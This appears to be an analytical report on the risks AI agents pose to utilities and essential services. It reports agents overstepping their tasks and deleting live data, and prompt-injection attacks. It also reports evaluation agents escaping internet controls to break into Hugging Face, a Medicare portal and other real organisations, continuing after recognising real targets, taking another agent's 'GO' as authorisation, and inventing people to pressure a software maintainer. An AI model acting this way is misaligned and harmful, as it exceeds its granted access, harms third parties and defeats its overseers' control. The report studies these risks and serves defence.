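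Other benchmarks give very different rates, partly because they count different things. On system tasks in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created test or draft scripts that nobody had asked for in up to 79% of runs. In up to 53%, they changed the working environment, for example by installing extra software or switching to another version of the code. Such acts are often harmless. In *SNARE* (2026), agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, on scenarios adaptively selected to provoke such behaviour. The problem persists in newer models. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), published in November, frontier agents averaged more than 95% on completing a curated set of tasks but only 37.0% on completing them safely.

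### Why a test rate isn't an accident rate

None of these figures can be used for d, the share of agents that do something destructive in a year. The researchers chose tasks on which agents might go wrong. Qu and colleagues kept a scenario only if a reckless script would set off more of its traps than a cautious script would, and only one in 32 of the instructions in Ji and colleagues' experiment was the fully explicit baseline. The researchers also gave very different acts the same weight. Qu and colleagues count an agent as overstepping whether it reads a private file without permission or erases the only copy of the passwords.

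Real deployments have safeguards that the tests removed. For example, Ji and colleagues switched off the step in which a person approves each action. They cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests, which may mean that this step stops fewer mistakes than one would hope. But it could also mean that most requests were fine.

The experiments don't measure how common such traps are in everyday work, and the accident rate depends heavily on this. As an invented example, suppose an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a year. If it overstepped in 20% of all tasks, its owner would see 200 unwanted actions a year and would presumably stop using it. Suppose instead that it oversteps only in tasks that contain a trap, and in 20% of those, and that one overstep in 100 destroys something important. If one task in 1,000 contains a trap, the agent causes an accident every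 500 years on average. If one task in ten does, it causes one every five years.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 real cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were in use. The count could also be biased, since Cyera sells protection against such damage and some victims never disclose it.

### How large the accidents were

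Agents sometimes use their permissions destructively by mistake. Replit's chief executive confirmed that his company's agent deleted live data, and Railway confirmed that it had to restore what PocketOS lost, so this is true whoever is right about Kiro. The cases involve several vendors and continue through 2026, with models that were among the best on the market at the time.

The accidents described here fall far short of serious damage. None killed or injured anyone or wrecked equipment, and none happened at a hospital, a telecoms company, a utility or a public body. The PocketOS outage lasted long enough to count as serious, but it affected people who had booked rental cars. Amazon's six-hour failure in March probably inconvenienced far more people, but online shopping isn't an essential service in the relevant sense, and it isn't clear that AI played any part in the failure. The cases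 from late 2026 are smaller still. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that an agent wiped a finished season from a production server in October. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers.

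The professor recovered his files from Dropbox, and PocketOS and Grigorev recovered their data with help from their cloud providers. In all three cases, a company the owner already paid had a copy that the agent had not destroyed, though the owner had not always known about it. Operators of essential services should not count on a provider that happens to have such a copy.

The lack of a known case at a utility is only mildly reassuring. Lemkin, Crane and the law professor all described their own incidents publicly, and the Kiro outage became known because employees talked to a newspaper. An engineer whose agent deleted a water company's records would more likely tell a manager, and perhaps a regulator, than post about it online. Utilities may also have few such agents so far, in which case the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how agents would behave there.

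Railway would have deleted the PocketOS volume just as quickly if it had held an ambulance service's dispatch records, provided the key and the location of the backups were the same. The harm in that case would have depended on whether the dispatchers could work without the records, and for how long.

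## Agents that are hijacked or act outside their task

At Replit and PocketOS, an agent damaged its owner's systems while doing a job the owner had given it. Agents can also do harm when they are hijacked by an outsider who wants that harm. (A criminal who runs his own agent hasn't hijacked it, since it does what its operator wants.) An agent can also go beyond its task without anyone directing it to, by using systems or methods that the task didn't authorise. Hijacking and overstepping need different defences, because keeping hostile text away from an agent won't stop it from exceeding its task on its own.

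### How an outsider takes over an agent

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the web page it has just opened and the server's latest error message as one continuous text. Training teaches the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, but no strict barrier separates the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. An attacker who gets a sentence into that text may therefore be able to steer the agent. This attack is called prompt injection.

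Suppose the water company's agent also reads the fault reports that customers submit on the website, and someone submits one telling the agent to delete the billing database. If the model treats this as an instruction, it issues the command, and the control plane checks only whether the agent's account may delete databases. The agent is then a "confused deputy", because a stranger with no account is using its permissions. The stranger could at worst stop customers from paying for a while if the agent has the narrow billing-server role, but could erase all four sets of records if it has the administrator role.

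An attacker can sometimes exploit an agent without writing to it directly. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

That scenario is invented, but Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, have carried out a real demonstration. They tested popular agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI on a job that vendors often advertise, checking somebody else's software for security flaws. Instructions hidden in the software led the agents to run malicious commands on the user's machine, and the agents' existing protections didn't prevent it. A security team that used an agent in this way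 could give an attacker access to its own computers.

AI Now's brief shows that the attack can succeed but doesn't state how often it does. Even a low success rate might not make an agent safe, because an attacker can usually try again. If each injected message had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 messages would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that ignores one message will probably ignore similar ones, and somebody may notice the attack before it succeeds. Still, the success rate per message can make an agent look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

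### Whether utilities should use agents at all

AI Now concludes that organisations shouldn't use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its argument has three steps.

1. Language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. This is a limit of their architecture, so better training won't remove it.
2. An agent that reads untrusted data is therefore unsafe if it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It is also unsafe if its output informs safety-critical decisions or feeds an automated process that doesn't clean its inputs.
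3. Human approval isn't an adequate remedy, because people who work under time pressure trust the machine too readily or tire of its requests.

Models often tell data from instructions, or agents that read web pages would be useless, so the claim about architecture is too strong if it means they never do. But AI Now's argument requires only that nobody can guarantee they will, which seems right. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but today's language models have no equivalent.

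Much then depends on what counts as untrusted data. An agent that reads only pressure readings from the company's own sensors meets none of AI Now's conditions, provided nobody has tampered with the sensors, but AI Now's advice would still rule it out. Few useful agents are so isolated, though. The water company's agent reads logs, which can contain text from outsiders, and a maintenance agent has to read suppliers' manuals and updates. As noted earlier, Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests, which may fit the point about human approval.

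The six government agencies take a more permissive position than AI Now. In their guidance, they accept that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, but they treat an agent as another IT system that operators should secure with the methods they already use. They advise operators to grant agents narrow permissions, check those permissions at each request and not just when the agent starts, separate agents from one another, and keep monitoring what the agents do. They also suggest considering whether simpler automation would do the job.

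A defender of limited use could add that utilities already rely on software that nobody can prove to be free of flaws, and they manage by putting it where a flaw can't do much harm. On this view, what an attacker could do with a hijacked agent matters more than whether he can hijack it. If the agent only has permission to restart one web server, the attacker can only restart that server.

AI Now and the agencies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. AI Now accepts that limiting an agent's autonomy can reduce the risk, and the agencies' rule that agents be used only for low-risk tasks would exclude most of the uses that worry AI Now. They differ mainly over agents that do minor jobs at important organisations. The agencies' position on these seems more reasonable, but only if an agent's permissions actually limit what it can reach, and events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on whether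 they do.

### Four cases from the summer of 2026

Three of the four cases began as cyber evaluations, in which an AI company or a government institute measures how well a model can hack. The agent usually has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off some safeguards to find out the most the model can do.

In July OpenAI was running a test of this kind on several models, including one it used only for research. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of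 private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, found that more than 700 agents took part, The Jerusalem Post reported. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the text they needed, but they expected the scoring to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

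Some agents refused to join in, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted the word "GO", and the paused agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although nobody with authority had approved it. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, in which an agent accepts a message from an unauthorised source as an order.

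OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had left the agents connected to the internet. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had some reason to believe that whatever they found was part of the exercise.

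The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs, all against one company. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued anyway.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
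- An internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for most of what happened, because an agent can't respect a boundary that its instructions describe incorrectly. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it worked out the truth.

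*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

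In the worst of these runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The refusal is slight evidence against AI Now's pessimism about human oversight, although a volunteer examining a stranger's code has more reason to be suspicious than an employee who has already approved many requests that day.

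The Medicare case is the most relevant to ordinary work because OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in the Australian parliament showing that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records or deleted data. The agent did create a small test file on the server. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports the government's view that no individual's medical data was accessed. This agent, too, lacked the usual safeguards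 of OpenAI's public models.

There are probably more cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

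| Systems reached | Activity began | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April (earliest case) | 24 July | about three months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | about eight weeks |
| GitHub, in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

"Operator" here means the organisation running the agent. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour. This was the best performance of the four, but the agents had already been active for three days. OpenAI had earlier warnings than the table suggests. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what this meant.

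The affected organisations were no better at noticing the intrusions, except for Hugging Face, which announced its intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Services Australia learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI sent to a public tip-off address on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its staff opened the email a day and a half later.

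Australia has since decided to require AI companies to report such behaviour immediately. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify deadlines, penalties or what counts as a model out of control. OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that it now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

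Long delays in detection like this are typical when information is stolen, because copying a file doesn't interrupt anything. Dispatchers would notice at once if an agent shut down their system, though they might not know why. But an agent with weeks of unnoticed access could reach many systems before anything visibly failed.

### What tests can tell us about ordinary use

The testers chose hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and in some runs gave faulty instructions. OpenAI stresses that outside tests involving its models, including AISI's, used settings that did not reflect ordinary deployment. In the July test, many tasks may have had no solution, and AISI's misconfigured prompts sometimes led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts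 don't fully explain it.

The rates also vary widely. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in roughly one run in 23,500. The two organisations counted different things and used different tasks, and neither figure is much help in predicting how an agent that looks after a web server would behave.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Both companies are judging their own products, but safeguards plausibly make a large difference, since Qu and colleagues found that how often a model overstepped depended heavily on the product around it.

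This is less reassuring for utilities that connect a model to their servers through their own code, because they don't get ChatGPT's protections unless they build something similar. A very low rate can also still produce many incidents. OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of runs, and something that happens once in ten million runs happens a hundred times in a billion.

Agents also behave like this outside tests. The PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing routine work when it used a key that nobody had given it for the job. Its actions were much cruder than the attack on Hugging Face, but in both cases an agent met an obstacle and looked for access it had not been given for its task.

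It is also unclear whether newer models will behave better. Anthropic reports that only the most recent of its three models stopped when it recognised a real target, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. OpenAI's investigation found that agents became more likely to look for hidden files and probe the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to its research model. OpenAI says the training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to overstep in the July test.

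It is also hard to know how most of these models would act if they were sure their targets were real. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test.

### Reaching systems without permission

No account of the four cases reports the loss of an essential service. The only outage they describe was inside OpenAI, where heavy activity by the agents on 4 July brought down a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July.

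The agents' goals probably explain much of this. They were looking for answers or statistics, and deleting a server seldom helps with that. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI's agents gained what amounted to administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers, which would probably have let them delete a lot. The agencies' hypothetical agent, which disables security updates to maximise uptime, shows how a different goal could make destructive action useful.

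These cases are therefore good evidence that agents can affect systems beyond their granted permissions, though weak evidence that they will destroy things. The premise about permissions is that agents "hold, or can obtain" dangerous ones, and these agents obtained them from organisations that had never dealt with the agents before. This somewhat weakens the case for limited use. A narrow role still restricts what an agent can do with its own account, and most agents will never look for another account, but a company that assigns such a role should also check what else the agent could reach from the machine it runs on.

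It also shows a limit to AI Now's advice. A water company that bans agents removes the risk that somebody will hijack its own, but other people's agents could still break in, as OpenAI's agent did with Services Australia's Medicare portal. Against those agents, the company has to rely on what protects it from human intruders, which is maintaining its internet-facing systems well and keeping anything essential from being reached through them.

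## People using agents to attack utilities

Someone attacking a utility can ask an agent to cause damage, which nobody had asked of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The attacker can also pick the target, correct the agent's mistakes and tell it to keep trying. The best-documented attempt of this kind happened in Monterrey, in northern Mexico.

### The Monterrey water utility

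Between December 2025 and February 2026, an intruder broke into the networks of several Mexican government organisations and stole a large amount of data, including civilian records. The security company Gambit uncovered the campaign and recovered much of the intruder's material. One of the victims was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, so Gambit brought in Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 items from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts written by AI models.

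The intruder used two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. At the water utility, events went like this:

1. In January 2026 the intruder got into the utility's office network, which is part of its IT.
2. The intruder told Claude to survey that network.
3. Claude found a server that connects the office network to the OT, recognised what it was for, and recommended it as a priority target.
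4. Claude studied the server and made two rounds of attempts to get in, all of which failed.
5. The intruder gave up on the server and went back to stealing data.

The intruder hadn't asked Claude to look for industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached any control systems or knew much about industrial equipment, though such knowledge might not have shown in this material. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

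OpenAI plays down its own part, telling Infosecurity Magazine that other companies' models had carried out the campaign and that the intruder used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise what they had taken (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Its statement is consistent with Dragos's description of the attack, in which Claude did most of the technical work. OpenAI has banned the accounts.

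### Faster work and no new weapons

Dragos concludes that AI greatly shortened the work but supplied no new ability to attack industrial equipment. Claude produced tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks, and it identified the route towards the operational technology within hours of getting access to the office network. The techniques were already public, and Dragos has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure in its investigations.

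Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on another security company's casework, similarly finds that AI helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is limited. Both companies sell protection and have some reason to exaggerate the threat, so their finding of limited evidence for new attacks is more credible. Dragos's advice that utilities buy better monitoring as well as stronger barriers deserves more suspicion, though it may still be right.

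Speed alone can increase the damage. In a hypothetical case, an intruder needs three weeks to attack one utility and succeeds one time in 50. The intruder can try 17 utilities in a year and will probably fail at all of them. If AI cuts the work to three days, the intruder can try about 120 and should expect two or three successes, even though each attack is no more likely to succeed. The assumed speedup is generous, because Dragos observed savings in writing tools and mapping the network, and other parts of an attack may take as long as before.

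AI may also change what an intruder attacks. The Monterrey intruder seems to have wanted data, and might have ignored the server if Claude hadn't explained why it mattered. Many criminals who break into office networks have no interest in pumps. If their AI tools routinely identify a connection to the pumps, some will presumably try to use it, perhaps only to have something more valuable to hold to ransom.

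### Tests on simulated networks

Some of AISI's hacking tests use whole practice networks, called cyber ranges. The model starts with access to the network and must link many steps, without human help, to reach an objective. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps but simulates an industrial control system.

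In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones but could not complete Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the model had completed both. Anthropic included AISI's findings on a later model, Claude Opus 5, in the system card it published with that model in July.

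| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| July | Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | not completed |

The industrial results are harder to interpret than the corporate ones. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could handle industrial equipment. Ten attempts is also a very small sample, so a model that succeeds in three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

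Progress on Cooling Tower has also been uneven. Opus 5 found at most three of the range's five hidden pieces of text, and Mythos 5 had not completed the range by July. AISI draws no strong conclusion about Opus 5's ability to attack operational technology. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as its strongest models yet on cyber tasks, but AISI had not announced a new Cooling Tower result on its blog by late November.

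Other tests also show that models are capable but unreliable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) ran frontier systems on several realistic practice networks in June. It found that they could complete a fair share of the tasks but were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

### The Frenos study

In October 2026, Frenos, another security company, published a study of whether models can plan attacks on industrial systems such as those that monitor water treatment. It tested ten models, which it didn't name. The results in Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, vary enormously:

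| Models | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | about 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

(Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.)

Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 tests of a single decision, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The percentages, including the figure of about 90%, refer only to the complete plans. Each model would have produced 252 of these if Frenos divided them evenly.

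**Frenos gave the models information about their targets and scored only their plans.** A real attacker has to find that information and then carry out the plan. Frenos says that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the study doesn't show AI choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. In Monterrey, Claude's plan was presumably plausible too, but it failed at the login.

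It is also hard to know why the best three models outscored the others. A low score might mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it often refuses such requests, and outsiders can't check which while the models' names are secret. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder, Harry Thomas, thinks better tools would have raised the scores. Like Dragos, Frenos sells security services, and its customers include the kind of operator the study might alarm.

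### What the simulations leave out

**Active defenders.** AISI's ranges record suspicious activity, but nobody acts on it, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. A newer range, "Doing Life", adds basic protection such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July, though Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. CyScenarioBench, a test built by the security company Irregular, includes monitoring that responds to the attacker. With their usual safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 scored 47.0% and Opus 5 scored 33.7% on the nine challenges that Anthropic ran.

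RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders, because models may soon complete all the practice ranges without them. But some real utilities aren't much better defended than a practice range. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation between IT and OT, and that only 46% found adequate monitoring of the industrial network. Organisations that pay for an assessment may not be typical, and Dragos sells products to fix these problems, but the figures suggest that a test without defenders may be fairly realistic for a small water company.

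Unfamiliar equipment can make a real plant harder to attack than AISI's ranges, which have common weaknesses built in and always contain a route to the objective. A real plant may have controllers of several makes and ages, connected in ways that only its own engineers understand, and may offer no route at all. AI is probably weakening this protection. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. In Monterrey, Claude read the manufacturer's documentation for the intruder.

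A simulation can count an attack as successful once a simulated machine stops or reports the wrong value. At a real waterworks, the tanks keep supplying customers for a while after a machine stops, and the pumps may have mechanical protection that no computer can switch off. To do serious damage, the attacker needs to know how the whole process behaves, which is a different skill from breaking into a network.

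Unless an attack does serious damage immediately, it has to cause a lasting outage. In a simulation, the attempt ends when the model reaches its objective, but staff at a real plant will notice that something has stopped and try to restart it, often by hand. The attacker would have to stop them from restarting it for hours or days.

Real systems are sometimes easier to disrupt than simulated ones. Sabin points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even an unsuccessful attack might interrupt a service. An agent that tries thousands of things quickly could plausibly do this by accident. AISI limits how much text a model may process in each attempt and expects that models would do better with a higher limit.

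### Why a failed test soon goes out of date

Cooling Tower went from never completed to completed in about a month, without Anthropic releasing a new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one from April, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations. So a more capable version was probably already in use when AISI published the failure. A utility reassured by the April result would have been relying on information that was out of date almost at once.

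AISI's broader measurements show equally fast progress. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI warns that the trend is not a forecast, and its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Still, utilities need to plan for models that don't exist yet, because industrial controllers often stay in service for a decade or more, and testing or upgrading them can interrupt service.

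The best models come with safeguards meant to stop them from helping attackers. When Anthropic had outside testers try to defeat Opus 5's safeguards, one firm completed a single harmful task after roughly 100 hours, and two others completed none. But safeguards don't always work, as the Monterrey intruder's success with Claude shows, and people can remove them from open-weight models.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One attempt at a cyber range with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, announced in April, open-weight models would match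 it between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat such a large jump, and in the Frenos study the best of them were far behind the top three models.

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI sorts its models by how dangerous their abilities are, under rules it calls the Preparedness Framework. For hacking, the top level is "Critical". In the April 2025 version of the rules, a model belongs there if it can do either of two things without human help:

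- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and turn them into working attacks;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The level below, "High", includes models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" refers to a model's general hacking ability, so a model can be at the Critical level without having been tested on a power station.

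GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

An outside evaluation supports some of this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it failed against fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's definition is about well-defended ones. OpenAI's own tests may have gone further, or the two companies may differ on what counts as well defended. Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, scoring 52% against 51%. If that is right, a utility that watches its network closely has kept more of its advantage than the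 label suggests.

### The attacks of summer 2026

On a Monday in late July, an operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes how the town used stored water while workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours. Other towns reported similar trouble between 26 and 28 July, and the FBI confirmed attacks on water and wastewater facilities in at least seven states. Some utilities told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Experts and federal officials suspected that Iran was responsible.

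On 19 August, American agencies warned of an "active threat" from AI-generated scripts aimed at programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps and other machinery. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* reports that the agencies called this an "evolution" in the attackers' capabilities. MD-RWA's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and EPA Issue Urgent Advisory*, a summary for water companies, reports that the attackers used the scripts to survey controllers and to read and write their data.

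Sabin (2026) writes in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that the device the scripts target played a key role in the attacks on water systems. That comes close to a confirmed case of AI-assisted disruption, but no public report up to December 2026 has established that an AI-generated script stopped a pump in Braham or anywhere else. Hackers were also already attacking such controllers by April, when the FBI and several other agencies issued a joint warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

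Sabin cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant around the same time and caused a four-day shutdown. Mueller has medium confidence that the same group was behind both sets of attacks, but even the type of plant is not public.

None of these attacks clearly caused serious damage, based on the published details. Braham had stored water, at least some of the boil-water notices were precautionary, and the shutdown in Britain reportedly did not affect the wider power supply. But Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. The number of targets matters more than the two-hour disruption in Braham, because AI seems mainly to add speed, and these attackers reached many utilities in a few days.

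Investigators could determine AI's role in the July outages by recovering the attackers' scripts from a utility that lost service, as Gambit did with the Monterrey intruder's scripts. Even if AI wrote the scripts, a person may have run them without further help from AI. Claude did more in Monterrey, where it surveyed the network and chose a target on its own.

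## How a computer failure becomes a failure of power, water or emergency services

A computer failure at a utility or another essential operator can reach the public by three routes:

- On the direct route, commands reach the OT and change a physical process, for example by opening a circuit breaker or stopping a pump.
- On the indirect route, the equipment still works, but the operator stops it because the company has lost its billing, scheduling or monitoring.
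- On the digital route, the service itself consists of computing, as with emergency calls, card payments and hospital records, so a computer failure is already a failure of the service.

The premise that essential services depend on systems within agents' reach is much easier to defend for some of these routes than for others.

### Opening breakers and stopping turbines

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened the breakers at more than 50 substations. A breaker is a large switch that cuts off the lines behind it when opened. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory. The breakers worked normally. The attackers had legitimate credentials, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack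 Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial systems. The control systems therefore carried out their commands, much as a cloud control plane carries out commands from any account with the right permissions.

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, people had to go to the substations and restore normal operation by hand (CCDCOE, *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*). All three power companies were still working under constraints after power returned, according to an American statement quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016).

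Attackers cut power in Ukraine again in December 2016. Hammer, a newsletter writer who reviewed the official record, lists the 2015 and 2016 attacks, both by Russian operators, as the only confirmed cases of a cyberattack cutting off power. CyOTE traces the groundwork for the 2015 attack back to May 2014, 19 months earlier.

Poland suffered a broader attack on 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and low temperatures. The national cyber emergency team described most of it a month later in CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It covered the rest in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The main energy targets fared as follows:

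- At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators, which could no longer control them remotely, but the farms went on generating.
- At a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to erase the plant's data.
- At a smaller plant that heats about 50,000 residents' homes, the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water.

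The smaller plant is the clearest example of the direct route. The attackers studied its network for a week, then stopped the controllers and changed their passwords to lock the staff out. The staff thought a contractor had made a mistake during maintenance. They began restoring the plant about half an hour after the attack, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers, reloaded the control programs from backups and got the plant running again. No customer lost heat or electricity.

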